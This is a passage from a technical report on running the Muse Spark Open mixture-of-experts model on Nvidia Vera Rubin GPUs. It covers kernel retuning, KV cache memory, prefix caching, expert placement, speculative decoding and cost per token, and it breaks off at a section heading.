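Arithmetic speed matters more when the model reads its input, a stage called prefill, because it can process many tokens in parallel and use each weight many times after reading it once. An input of 100,000 tokens requires about 8.4 quadrillion operations, not counting attention. At the rated speeds without sparsity, that takes 0.84 seconds with the arithmetic capacity of one GB200 GPU, 0.56 with that of one GB300 and 0.24 with that of one Rubin. The Muse agent therefore benefits mainly from the faster arithmetic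 when it opens a long web page for the first time, and mainly from the faster memory when it writes a long answer.

Decoding for many users at once lies between the two. On Rubin, each weight has to be used for about 500 tokens every time it is read before arithmetic takes longer than memory access. An expert in Muse Spark Open handles only one token in 32 on average, so the expert layers would need a batch of roughly 16,000 tokens to reach that threshold. The threshold is almost the same on GB300, because arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth increase by similar factors from GB300 to Rubin. The batch sizes that work well on GB300 should therefore also work well on Rubin, apart from the effects of communication and the KV cache.

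### Making Blackwell code fast on Rubin

Moving a model to a new GPU doesn't require new weights. Most of the work is on kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. When Nvidia went from Hopper to Blackwell, engineers had to rewrite major kernels from scratch because the old ones didn't run on the new chip. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, as Ibarra and colleagues explain, so a company can start serving a model soon after its racks arrive and improve the speed later.

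In September, Together AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, ran its Blackwell matrix kernels on a Rubin GPU without changes. The NVFP4 kernel reached 14.7 petaflops, well above the B200's theoretical maximum of 9 but only 42% of Rubin's rated 35. An 8-bit kernel reached 44% of Rubin's 8-bit limit.

The old NVFP4 kernel used Blackwell's shorter step along each row, which limits it to 16.8 petaflops on Rubin. The engineers switched to the longer step and expected the speed to double, but it barely changed. The kernel was still supplying numbers at the old rate, although the Tensor Cores could now take them in twice as fast.

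The engineers then reduced the data the kernel had to deliver. A matrix kernel divides the result into tiles and calculates them separately, so two neighboring tiles may each fetch the same inputs. In the new version, two tiles share one copy of those inputs. This was awkward on Blackwell because the two tiles' results filled the small memory that serves the Tensor Cores, leaving no room for the NVFP4 scales. Rubin has one-eighth more of this memory, which is enough for both the results and the scales.

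The remaining problem was that the Tensor Cores had to wait for each set of tiles to arrive. A kernel on Rubin can use 328 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory, up from 228 on Blackwell, so it can fetch more tiles before the Tensor Cores need them. The NVFP4 kernel ran at 17.1 petaflops with three sets of tiles in the queue, 20.6 with four and 22.2 with five. The 8-bit kernel was fastest with five sets and slowed with six, so engineers have to test each format to find its best setting.

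Retuning made the NVFP4 kernel about 1.5 times as fast, bringing it to 64% of the rated speed. Together AI found it competitive with Nvidia's own kernels. Together AI used a pre-production GPU and early software, so later results may be better. The test used very large matrices, which resemble those in prefill or training. A Muse user waiting for an answer would gain less from retuning, because memory limits the speed of generating text.

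Other features of Rubin help more with decode if engineers adapt the kernels to use them. In a mixture of experts, each expert's weights are at a different address in memory. On Blackwell, a kernel that moves from one expert to the next has to rewrite a small record of where the data is, then wait for that change to take effect. On Rubin, the kernel can include the new address in the load instruction. Ibarra and colleagues expect this to speed up decode in small batches. Rubin also lets a kernel start on parts of the previous kernel's output as they are finished, which shortens the gaps between the many kernels that produce each token.

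### Placing weights near the units that use them

A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, each with part of the memory close to it. In a post on data placement, NVIDIA calls a die and its nearby memory a locality domain. Either die can read all of the GPU's memory, but data from the far side has to cross a link, which takes longer and uses more power. Rubin also has two dies, so data placement matters there too.

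Nvidia tested the effect on Blackwell with a physics simulation. It divided the GPU in two so that each half used only its own memory. With power limited to 400 watts, the simulation ran up to 2.25 times as fast, because the chip no longer used power to move data between the dies. At higher power limits, some versions ran slightly slower than on the undivided GPU, because the halves had to exchange results by a slower route. Nvidia calls the technique exploratory and does not recommend dividing the GPU this way for general use, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

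Experts should be easier to split between dies than a physics simulation, because each works without the others' weights. If engineers spread Muse Spark Open over 64 GPUs, each GPU would hold four of the 256 experts in a layer, and each of its two dies could keep two of them in its own memory. Only the data for each token, which is much smaller than the weights, would have to cross between the dies. In its October announcement of Vera Rubin support, vLLM (2026) lists "locality-aware MoE" (mixture of experts) alongside kernels tuned for Rubin.

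### Checking the answers

Even a correct new kernel can change a model's answers slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can alter the last digits. In a mixture-of-experts model, if two experts have almost equal scores for a token, this difference can change which one receives it. Engineers can check a new kernel by comparing its output with a slower reference version's and then running the whole model on test questions.

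Compressing a model to 4 bits is riskier than changing its kernels, although results with other models are encouraging. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8, vLLM (2026) reported that an NVFP4 version matched the quality of the full-precision model. Qwen3.8 is a mixture-of-experts model with 512 experts and 2.4 trillion weights, three times the size of Muse Spark Open. Still, compression affects some models more than others, and short tests may miss errors that build up over an agent's many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 50-step task without error about 95% of the time. At 99.7% per step, that falls to about 86%.

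### How ready Muse is for Rubin

Meta optimized the NVFP4 version of Muse Spark Open for Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Because Rubin supports the same format, Meta can move these weights without compressing them again, and the answers should be almost identical. Meta would have to test the quality of the answers again if it adopted Rubin's 3-bit weights or dropped half of the attention scores.

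Meta's engineers also did similar tuning in the February work on DeepSeek's models. Working with Nvidia, they reached 26,200 input tokens and 10,100 output tokens per second for each GB200 GPU, vLLM reports. They compressed the data sent to experts on other GPUs to 4 bits per value, a quarter of the 16-bit size. They also merged several kernels into one, so the GPU did not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. The same methods apply to Muse Spark Open, but engineers would have to adjust the kernels to its layer and expert sizes.

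Nvidia released its own NVFP4 version of the small Muse Glimmer on 1 September (NVIDIA, 2026). The setup guide in vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes the NVFP4 kernels as "Blackwell-only". That restriction probably no longer applies, because Rubin can run Blackwell kernels and the guide dates from August, before vLLM announced its support for Rubin.

There is less public evidence about the larger model, Muse Spark Open. vLLM announced support for Vera Rubin on 9 October and for Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Its summary of the Muse announcement lists Nvidia and AMD hardware, with initial support for Google's TPU chips, but does not name Rubin, although its 23 October summary for another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, does. Muse Spark Open can probably run on Rubin with vLLM's general support, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has tuned the kernels for it.

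## How serving Muse can be made faster and cheaper

In October, Nvidia and Meta promised "optimizations across workflows" in Nvidia's release, but listed no methods. The best guide to what they might do is the software Nvidia already uses on Vera Rubin. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, names the main methods for running agents on Vera Rubin racks. CoreWeave, a cloud company, names several of the same methods for its own Rubin systems.

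Meta has described only a few methods for Muse itself. It supplies 4-bit weights for Muse Spark Open, has written new kernels for the model and charges less for input that its system has recently processed. Meta also lists TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for running language models, among the programs that support Muse Spark Open, so Nvidia's methods can probably be used with that model. Neither company has published a list of the methods used to serve the Muse app.

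Suppose a user asks the Muse app to find walking boots under $150. The agent opens a shop's website on the user's virtual machine. Its software then sends the model the agent's instructions, its memories about the user, the conversation so far and the text of the page. The model replies with a short command, such as an instruction to open a particular link.

### Reading the input and writing the reply

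The model reads the input during prefill, at a speed limited mainly by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and writes the reply during decode, at a speed limited by memory bandwidth. Decode can't process tokens together as prefill does, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

If the shop's page has 20,000 tokens, a Rubin GPU running at its rated speed would take about 0.05 seconds to do Muse Spark Open's arithmetic for it, not counting attention. Generating a 300-token reply for one user on one GPU would take at least 0.37 seconds because of the GPU's limited memory bandwidth.

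Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they run on the same GPU. A prefill of 100,000 tokens occupies a Rubin GPU for at least 0.24 seconds, and during that time the GPU generates no tokens for its other users. Software can split the prefill into pieces and run decode steps between them. This shortens the pauses for other users but delays the start of the response to the new request.

Disaggregated serving runs the two stages on separate GPUs. One group processes the input and sends its stored results to another group, which generates the reply. Engineers can then choose the batch size and how to split the model across GPUs for each stage. NVIDIA credits the method with helping GB200 racks reach nearly 50% more performance per GPU than ordinary Blackwell servers in a test with Llama 3.1 405B. The servers ran both stages on the same GPUs, but they also had far fewer GPUs joined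 by NVLink, so disaggregation explains only part of the gain.

The two groups must work at matching rates, or one will sit idle while requests pile up at the other. Meta and Nvidia's February work on DeepSeek's models gives realistic example speeds of 26,200 input tokens or 10,100 output tokens per second for each GB200 GPU.

| New input per request | Output per request | Requests per second, prefill GPU | Requests per second, decode GPU | GPUs needed |
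|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3.3 | 10.1 | About 3 prefill for each decode |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 26.2 | 10.1 | About 2.6 decode for each prefill |

An agent that opens long web pages has a workload like the one in the top row, while an agent that reasons at length about short messages is closer to the bottom row. The Muse app's traffic probably shifts between these two patterns during the day, so Meta would have to reassign GPUs as it changes. Disaggregation also requires a copy of the weights in each group of GPUs and a fast link between the groups. With light traffic or short inputs, this overhead can outweigh the benefit.

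### What the KV cache holds

The prefill GPUs send their results to the decode GPUs as the KV cache. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token, both of which are short lists of numbers. For each later token, the model uses the earlier token's key to calculate how relevant that token is, then adds its value in proportion to that relevance. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so the system can store them instead of recalculating them as the text grows.

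For ordinary attention, the size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 covers the key and the value, and a KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps. vLLM (2026) gives the figures for MiniMax-M3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has four KV heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so at 8 bits per number a token takes up 1,024 bytes per layer. The total of 61,440 bytes per token implies 60 layers. The newer MiniMax-M3.1-Flash stores its cache in NVFP4 and needs 34,560 bytes per token.

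| Length of the session | 8-bit cache | NVFP4 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens | 1.8 GB | 1.0 GB |
| 200,000 tokens | 12.3 GB | 6.9 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 61.4 GB | 34.6 GB |

On four Blackwell Ultra GPUs, vLLM could fit 76 sessions of 256,000 tokens with MiniMax's newer model and 28 with the older one. Part of the difference comes from the newer model's smaller weights. MiniMax also trained that model to work with a 4-bit cache. Muse might lose accuracy if Meta compressed its cache as much without similar training.

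The size of Muse Spark Open's cache depends on the model's layers and heads. If it needed as much memory per token as MiniMax-M3's does at 8 bits, the 117 GB left after loading the model's weights onto two Rubin GPUs would hold the caches for nine sessions of 200,000 tokens each. One reason NVIDIA (2026) gives for using NVFP4 weights is that the memory they free can hold caches for more users.

The cache saves arithmetic but increases the amount of data read during decode, because ordinary attention reads the whole history for every new token. If Muse Spark Open's cache took as much memory per token as MiniMax-M3's, a 200,000-token history would add 12.3 GB to the 24 GB of weights the model reads for one token. Requests in a batch can share the weights, but each has its own history, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache data read per request.

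A July test of the model Kimi K3 shows the effect, according to 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026), a Chinese-language report. The test ran ten requests at a time on eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. When the input grew from 64,000 to 200,000 tokens, decode slowed by a factor of 3.3 with the serving program vLLM but only 1.25 with another, SGLang. The report attributes SGLang's smaller slowdown mainly to a setting that divided each request's cache among all eight GPUs, so they could read it in parallel. The two setups also differed in other ways, and vLLM finished the shorter requests sooner.

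MiniMax's models reduce memory reads differently, by scoring blocks of 128 tokens for relevance and then reading the full keys and values of only the 16 best blocks. In long sessions, this cuts memory traffic for attention to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be. Because the method is part of a model's design, Meta could not simply switch it on in a finished Muse model that had been trained to use all earlier tokens.

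### Processing each page only once

Each input in the search for boots repeats the history of the task so far. With prefix caching, the system finds the longest opening stretch of the new input that matches text in its cache and processes only the rest.

NVIDIA (2026) published data on 230 coding and business sessions of more than ten responses each. The median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. If a session's context grew evenly between those lengths, its input would average 115,000 tokens per response. Without a cache, the model would process 300 × 115,000 = 34.5 million tokens. With perfect reuse, it would process each token only once, for a total of about 200,000.

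The table applies this to Muse Spark Open on one Rubin GPU at its rated speed, leaving out attention. The costs use the July prices for Meta's API.

| Share of input reused | Tokens processed | Arithmetic time | Price of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 million | 83 seconds | $43.13 |
| 95% | 1.7 million | 4.1 seconds | $7.07 |
| 99.4% (perfect reuse) | 200,000 | 0.5 seconds | $5.40 |

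*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a reuse rate above 95% for the recorded coding sessions in its benchmark. In this example, a system at 95% would still process almost nine times as many tokens as necessary, so the last few percentage points are worth pursuing. However, fewer sessions reach the later responses, and the potential savings are smaller in shorter sessions.

Caching reduces the price of input much less than it reduces the computation, because Meta still charges for cached input. LLM Reference, a site that tracks models and their prices, lists the same rates for Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta charged for version 1.1 in July, with an 88% discount on cached input. This large discount is good evidence that Meta's API reuses earlier results, but we can infer little from it about Meta's own costs, which include the memory that holds the cache.

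Prefix caching works only up to the first difference between the old text and the new. If software puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the keys and values of everything after it change, even though the words are the same. Engineers therefore put fixed text first and changing details last. The Muse agent's basic instructions and tool descriptions are probably the same for many users, so one cached copy could serve them all if the personal details came afterwards.

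According to NVIDIA, Muse Spark Open uses context compaction to continue through long tasks. Compaction usually replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which shrinks the cache and speeds up decode. But the model has to process the summary and any text that follows it before it can continue. The summary may also omit a detail the model needs later, such as the user's shoe size.

### Sending the request to the right GPU

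A cache saves work only if the next request can reach it. An ordinary load balancer sends each request to the least busy GPU, which may hold none of the user's history. Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, instead compares how much work the request would take on different GPUs, which Nvidia calls KV-aware routing.

Suppose one GPU holds 195,000 tokens of a 200,000-token session but has a queue, while another is idle and holds none of them. At the rated speed, the idle GPU would need 0.48 seconds to process the whole session. The busy one would need 0.01 seconds for the new tokens, so it is the better choice as long as its queue is shorter than about 0.47 seconds.

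This can fail when many requests need the same cache at once. Muse Spark Open can divide a task among subagents, copies of the model that work on separate parts. If ten subagents start from the same history, the system has reason to send their requests to the same GPUs. It then has to make them wait, copy the cache elsewhere or process the history again. Quilici and colleagues built such bursts into their benchmark because they are common in real agent traffic.

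### Moving idle context out of the way

A session's cache takes up GPU memory even while the agent waits for a web page or the user's approval. NVIDIA describes a system that frees this memory by moving idle caches to the memory of the Vera CPUs, which hold up to 1.5 terabytes each, and returning them when the agent resumes. Caches that stay idle longer can go to shared storage, which Meta may build partly with the BlueField-4 chips in the October agreement.

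Nvidia rates the link between a Vera CPU and its Rubin GPUs at 1.8 terabytes per second. Even at half that speed, copying a 12.3 GB cache back to a GPU would take about 14 milliseconds, while processing the 200,000 tokens again would take at least 0.48 seconds of one GPU's time.

The benefit of keeping the cache in storage is less clear. If storage delivered less than about 26 GB per second, loading the cache would take longer than recalculating it at the rated speed. Loading might still be worthwhile, since the GPU could do other work in the meantime. For a short session, it may be simpler to delete the cache and recalculate it if needed.

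Meta could not keep every session's cache in fast memory. If each of the Muse app's roughly 2.5 million daily users left one 200,000-token session open, and Muse's cache took as much memory per token as MiniMax-M3's, the caches would fill 31 petabytes, as much as the GPU memory of nearly 1,500 Vera Rubin racks. Most sessions are probably far shorter, but the saving from reusing caches still depends on how well the software predicts which users will come back soon.

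### Spreading the experts over a rack

Expert parallelism places a model's experts on different GPUs, which exchange each token's data over NVLink. Engineers can spread Muse Spark Open's experts over as few as two Rubin GPUs or over all 72 in a rack.

The table shows how this affects memory use on Rubin GPUs with NVFP4 weights. It assumes every GPU also keeps its own copy of the shared weights, about 10 GB, and it leaves out working memory.

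| GPUs sharing one set of experts | Experts per layer on each GPU | Expert weights on each GPU | Memory left for the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 225 GB | 54 GB |
| 8 | 32 | 56 GB | 222 GB |
| 72 | 4 | 7 GB | 271 GB |

Going from two GPUs to eight frees most of the memory. Going from eight to 72 adds only about 22% more room for the cache, but it cuts the expert weights on each GPU to an eighth. According to NVIDIA, the time needed to load expert weights limits systems that aim for high speed per user. A GPU with four experts per layer has much less to load.

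Spreading the experts across GPUs adds communication, because a token's data may have to visit eight GPUs and return at every expert layer. Some experts are also busier than others, and the GPUs have to wait for the slowest among them. With four places on each of 72 GPUs, there are 288 places for 256 experts, so engineers could use the other 32 for second copies of the busiest ones.

Spreading the experts across GPUs helps less in prefill, where arithmetic is the main limit, and not at all with the small Muse Glimmer, which has no experts. It also makes the GPUs depend on one another, so a fault in one can interrupt requests on all of them.

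Long agent tasks set a further limit, because a rack would probably fill its memory with session histories well before it made full use of its Tensor Cores. With a cache the size of MiniMax-M3's, a rack arranged as in the last row of the table would have room for about 1,600 sessions of 200,000 tokens. Each expert would then handle about 50 tokens per step, a tenth of the number at which arithmetic on Rubin starts to take longer than reading the weights.

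### Joining many small programs into one

Each layer of a model runs as a series of kernels. One kernel might send tokens to their experts, others multiply matrices, and another collects the results. A fused kernel, like those in the February work on DeepSeek's models, combines several of these steps so that the chip reads and writes memory less often.

MegaMoE, a fused kernel that NVIDIA attributes to DeepSeek, handles the expert part of a layer. Koparkar describes it as combining calculation with communication between GPUs. A GPU can therefore work on the tokens it already has instead of sitting idle until the rest arrive.

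vLLM's version for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash runs 20% faster in prefill, measured by the time the kernel takes, but raises prefill throughput by only 7%. Those two figures imply that the kernel accounts for about a third of prefill time, so the rest of the work dilutes the gain.

Meta's own kernels for Muse Spark Open can also speed up individual operations much more than the whole system. Meta wrote them in Helion, a language for kernels that can run on chips from different makers, to handle operations such as rescaling numbers and compressing them to fewer bits. According to PyTorch, they run between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast on GB300 as kernels written for specific hardware. On AMD's MI350 GPUs, the whole system produced 3% more tokens per second. For example, a kernel that takes up 4% of the running time saves only about 3% of the total even if it becomes four times as fast.

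Meta has also written what it calls megakernels for the model, which fuse several operations into one long-running program to shorten the wait for each token. Fusion helps most when the GPU serves few users. If a model runs 600 kernels for each token and loses a microsecond between kernels, the gaps add up to 0.6 milliseconds, half the time one Rubin GPU needs to read Muse Spark Open's weights for a token (1.2 milliseconds). In a large batch with 50-millisecond steps, the same gaps would take up about 1% of the time.

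Engineers have to fit a fused kernel to a particular chip, number format and model, and retune it when one of these changes. Helion can do part of the tuning automatically, which is useful to Meta because it runs both Nvidia and AMD hardware and has released several versions of Muse since April.

### Guessing several tokens and checking them together

Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, uses some of the arithmetic capacity that is idle during decode. A small extra part of the model, or a separate draft model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes input, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. It generates the next token itself, so each pass produces at least one token. If the checking rule is exact, guessing doesn't change the answer's quality.

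If the model accepts each guess with probability p, a pass with k guesses produces 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ tokens on average.

| Chance that the model accepts a guess | Tokens per pass, 3 guesses | Tokens per pass, 7 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Longer guesses help only when the text is predictable. An agent's output may often be predictable, for example when the agent copies a product name from a page or fills in the fixed format of a command. Nvidia describes a system that guesses up to three tokens, while vLLM recommends seven for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash on Nvidia GPUs and three on AMD GPUs.

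A poor draft model wastes computation because the main model rejects its guesses. In the Kimi K3 test, the main model rejected nearly all the guesses, but this was because the testers had used random text, so the results don't represent ordinary traffic. The acceptance rate can also fall in long sessions if the draft model was trained only on short ones. NVIDIA trained a draft model for MiniMax-M3 on passages of 4,000 tokens, then on passages of 16,000, and found that the second stage raised the acceptance rate on long text. Muse sessions can be much longer than 16,000 tokens.

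Guessing tokens ahead saves less time in a mixture-of-experts model, because the guesses may need different experts. If the router chose experts at random, three guesses and the token before them would use about 30 experts per layer instead of eight. The machine would then read 112 billion of Muse Spark Open's weights per pass instead of 42 billion. With a single GPU's bandwidth, the extra reading would cancel the gain from guessing at a 70% acceptance rate.

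This extra reading causes less delay when the experts are spread over a rack, because GPUs that would have been idle can read the additional experts at the same time. Larger batches also help. With 100 requests in a batch, the GPUs already read nearly all the experts at every step, so guessing adds only about 4% to the reading. Multi-token prediction loses its value again in very large batches, where arithmetic limits speed and each rejected guess takes time from another user's work.

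Nvidia varies its methods by model. For its November benchmark results, it highlighted MegaMoE with DeepSeek's model and multi-token prediction with Alibaba's Qwen. Engineers would have to test different combinations to find the best one for Muse.

### Choosing between speed and cost

With all these methods, the operator must still choose a batch size, which sets the balance between throughput and interactivity. NVIDIA's *ai inference* presents the best combinations a system can reach as a Pareto curve, along which the operator can improve one measure only by giving up some of the other.

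On Rubin, vLLM ran MiniMax-M3.1-Flash at up to 724.9 tokens per second for each user at one end of the trade-off between speed and throughput, and at up to 191,500 tokens per second for each GPU at the other. The second figure is for total tokens, so it probably includes input, much of which an agent benchmark would take from the cache.

Better software can move the whole line or only part of it. Fused kernels with shorter gaps between them mostly help at the fast end. A smaller KV cache mostly helps at the high-throughput end, where memory for histories limits batch size. A single reported speedup therefore applies to one part of the line, and customers working at another part may see a different gain.

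For a chat, the useful speed depends on how much the agent does before it answers. Suppose the search for boots takes 20 steps, and in each step the model writes 300 tokens and the websites take two seconds to respond.

| Speed for the user | Time spent writing | Time for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 10 minutes | 10 minutes 40 seconds |
| 50 tokens per second | 2 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
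| 200 tokens per second | 30 seconds | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 600 tokens per second | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |

Raising the speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second saves the user a minute and a half. Raising it again to 600 saves only 20 seconds more, because the websites take most of the remaining time, and this last increase is likely to be the most expensive. A middle setting may therefore suit the Muse app better than the fastest one.

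Response time also depends on the delay before the first token, not just on writing speed. In a provisional benchmark run with Kimi K3, NVIDIA served 1,024 requests at once on 32 Rubin GPUs, at about 50 tokens per second per request. One request in ten waited more than 4.7 seconds for its first token. At that rate, about two steps in a 20-step task would wait that long.

For the nightly memory review, 10 tokens per second would be enough, since a job of 6,000 tokens would finish in 10 minutes. Meta could also skip the methods that only help individual users for these jobs. It would need to be a little more careful with the checks that the agent makes during the day, because a check for a price drop can wait a few minutes but a reminder to leave for the airport can't.

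Many errands start while the user is watching and finish after the user has left. For example, a user may watch the agent compare the first few pairs of boots, then close the app. Meta could then move the task to cheaper, slower GPUs, but it would have to transfer the KV cache or process the history again. If the task had only a step or two left, moving it could cost more than it saved.

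## How large the measured gains are

In Nvidia's published figures, Vera Rubin outperforms GB300 by a factor of 1.75 to 30, depending on the model, the speed each user gets and whether the comparison is per GPU or per megawatt. As of early December 2026, nobody had published a measurement of a Muse model on Vera Rubin. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, which compares the cost of running models on different chips, listed Muse Spark Open in late October but had no result for it at 50 tokens per second per user on any of its five systems. It did not cover Rubin.

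Other large mixture-of-experts models are the best guide to Muse Spark Open's gains on Rubin because they make similar demands on memory and on the links between GPUs. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which puts it between DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), two of the models that companies have tested on Rubin. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that its 4-bit weights need about six Rubin GPUs, while those of Muse Spark Open fit on two.

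A comparison of Rubin and GB300 has to use the same model on both. vLLM's highest throughput per GPU for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash on Rubin is 3.8 times Nvidia's highest for Muse Spark Open on GB300, but MiniMax's model has only about half as many weights, so the ratio is a poor measure of the difference between the chips.

### The main results

Two of the main results come from AgentX, the benchmark that Quilici and colleagues released in August. It replays sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published recordings leave out the users' text and code but keep the length and timing of each request, the context it reuses and any subagents. The replay includes the original pauses for tools, so idle caches take up memory as they would in a real service. Because the text is removed, AgentX can measure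 speed but not answer quality.

Nvidia ran AgentX with DeepSeek V4 Pro on Vera Rubin and reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300, at 160 tokens per second per user. Koparkar also reports that the cost per million tokens was up to 35 times lower. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed these results when Nvidia published them in August. The results exclude any gain from running the agent's tools on Vera CPUs.

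In October, vLLM (2026) reported that Vera Rubin delivered 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of GB200 on AgentX, at the same speed per user. Engineers from Nvidia and the software companies Inferact and Red Hat worked on that test. In a separate test with a model that processes images as well as text, vLLM measured up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300.

In the November results, NVIDIA reported that Vera Rubin delivered 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 across three models. With the same number of requests on each system, users got their answers 3 to 5 times as fast. The results come from MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It uses coding and office tasks and checks the model's tool calls against reference values. A separate test has the model fix real software bugs, to catch any speed gained by giving worse answers.

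| Who ran it | Model or workload | Baseline | Speed per user | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July | DeepSeek R1 | GB200 with 2025 software | About 150 tokens per second | 10× per megawatt |
| NVIDIA, August | DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX | GB300 | 160 tokens per second | Up to 30× per megawatt |
| vLLM, October | AgentX | GB200 | The same on both systems | 7.8× per GPU |
| NVIDIA, November | Kimi K3 on MLPerf Endpoints | GB300 | At least 50 tokens per second | Over 10× per kilowatt |

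CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and a simple test in which each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Muse's long sessions are more like AgentX than like this test. All four results come from Nvidia, its partners or a company that rents out Nvidia hardware.

### Working through the Kimi K3 result

The MLPerf result for Kimi K3 is the easiest to check, because Nvidia published the number of GPUs, the power and the number of requests for both systems. The last four rows of the table can be calculated from the rows above them.

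| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Average speed per user (tokens per second) | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.90 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Power per GPU | 3.15 kW | 1.25 kW | 2.5 |
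| Requests per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The same data show a gain of 28 times per GPU but 11 times per kilowatt, because each Rubin GPU accounts for 2.5 times as much power as the GPU it is compared with (28 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 11). The per-kilowatt figure matters more to a company whose sites are short of electricity, and the per-GPU figure to one that can't get enough chips.

Both ratios depend on how lightly the GB300 system was loaded. It handled only one request per GPU, so each read of the model's weights served far fewer users. It also averaged 56 tokens per second, slightly faster than the 50 the test required. An operator could probably have added some requests before the speed fell to 50, which would have narrowed the gap.

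The response speeds of the GB300 and Rubin systems matched only in average token rate, although *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes them as the same. The slowest tenth of requests waited at least 2.3 seconds for a first token on GB300 and at least about twice that on Rubin.

The power figures are less certain than the token counts. Nvidia's text refers to provisioned power, the amount set aside for a system whether or not it uses all of it, while the footnote refers to operating power. For GB300, 1.25 kilowatts per GPU looks low compared with about 1.8 in Meta's GB200 cluster, although Meta's figure covers more equipment. A higher figure for GB300 would increase Rubin's lead per kilowatt. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but Nvidia's Rubin result was still provisional in November.

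### Electricity for a million tokens

A kilowatt is 1,000 joules per second, so dividing a system's power by its token rate gives the energy per token:

100,890 joules per second ÷ 41,414 tokens per second ≈ 2.44 joules per token

A million tokens on Rubin therefore take 2.44 million joules, or about 0.68 kWh. The same calculation for GB300 gives 27.1 joules per token, or 7.5 kWh per million. At 8 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million Kimi K3 tokens costs about 5 cents on Rubin and 60 cents on GB300.

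### Adding hardware, buildings and idle time

Electricity is a small part of the total cost, which also depends on the price of the machines and how much of the time they are busy:

cost per million tokens = (hardware + buildings + electricity + upkeep, per GPU-hour) ÷ (millions of tokens per GPU-hour when busy × share of time busy)

For a company that owns its machines, Ibarra and colleagues estimate the top line of this formula at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. Electricity at 8 cents per kWh makes up about 25 cents of the Rubin figure. Nvidia and Meta have not published what Meta pays.

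In the Kimi K3 test, a Rubin GPU produced 4.66 million tokens per hour and a GB300 GPU produced 0.166 million. If both were busy all the time, a million tokens would cost $0.77 on Rubin and $14.24 on GB300, about 19 times as much. For comparison, Meta's July API price was $4.25 per million output tokens. An operator would have little reason to run GB300 at this setting if a slower, cheaper one would do.

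Total cost usually falls by less than electricity when a new chip costs much more, but in this example it falls by more. Two divisions explain the difference:

- The saving in electricity is the gain in tokens per GPU divided by the increase in power per GPU: 28 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 11.
- The saving in total cost is the same gain divided by the increase in cost per GPU-hour: 28 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 19.

Cost per token therefore falls by less than electricity per token only if the cost of a GPU-hour has risen by a larger factor than the GPU's power use. This happened when Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with GB300 on DeepSeek R1. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt but only about 5 times as many per dollar. Those figures imply that a Rubin GPU needs about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300 GPU, well below the 2.5 times in Nvidia's MLPerf data. SemiAnalysis counts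 all the power a site must provide for each GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

Idle time can also reduce the saving. An idle GPU uses less electricity, but its owner still pays for the hardware and the building. If Meta kept its Rubin GPUs busy half the time and its GB300 GPUs 90% of the time, the cost advantage in the Kimi K3 example would drop from 19 times to about 10, slightly less than the electricity saving. New racks may well be idle more often at first, while engineers test them and move work over.

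Meta has already paid for the machines it owns, so keeping them running costs much less than the formula gives. Suppose a Rubin GPU does three times as much work as a GB300 GPU on slow background jobs. Replacing one GB300 GPU would then take a third of a Rubin GPU, at $1.19 per hour. Electricity for the old GPU would probably cost less than 20 cents per hour. Meta would therefore have good reason to keep its GB300 racks for jobs such as Muse's nightly memory review, unless it needed their power or floor space for something more valuable.

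### How user speed changes the ratio

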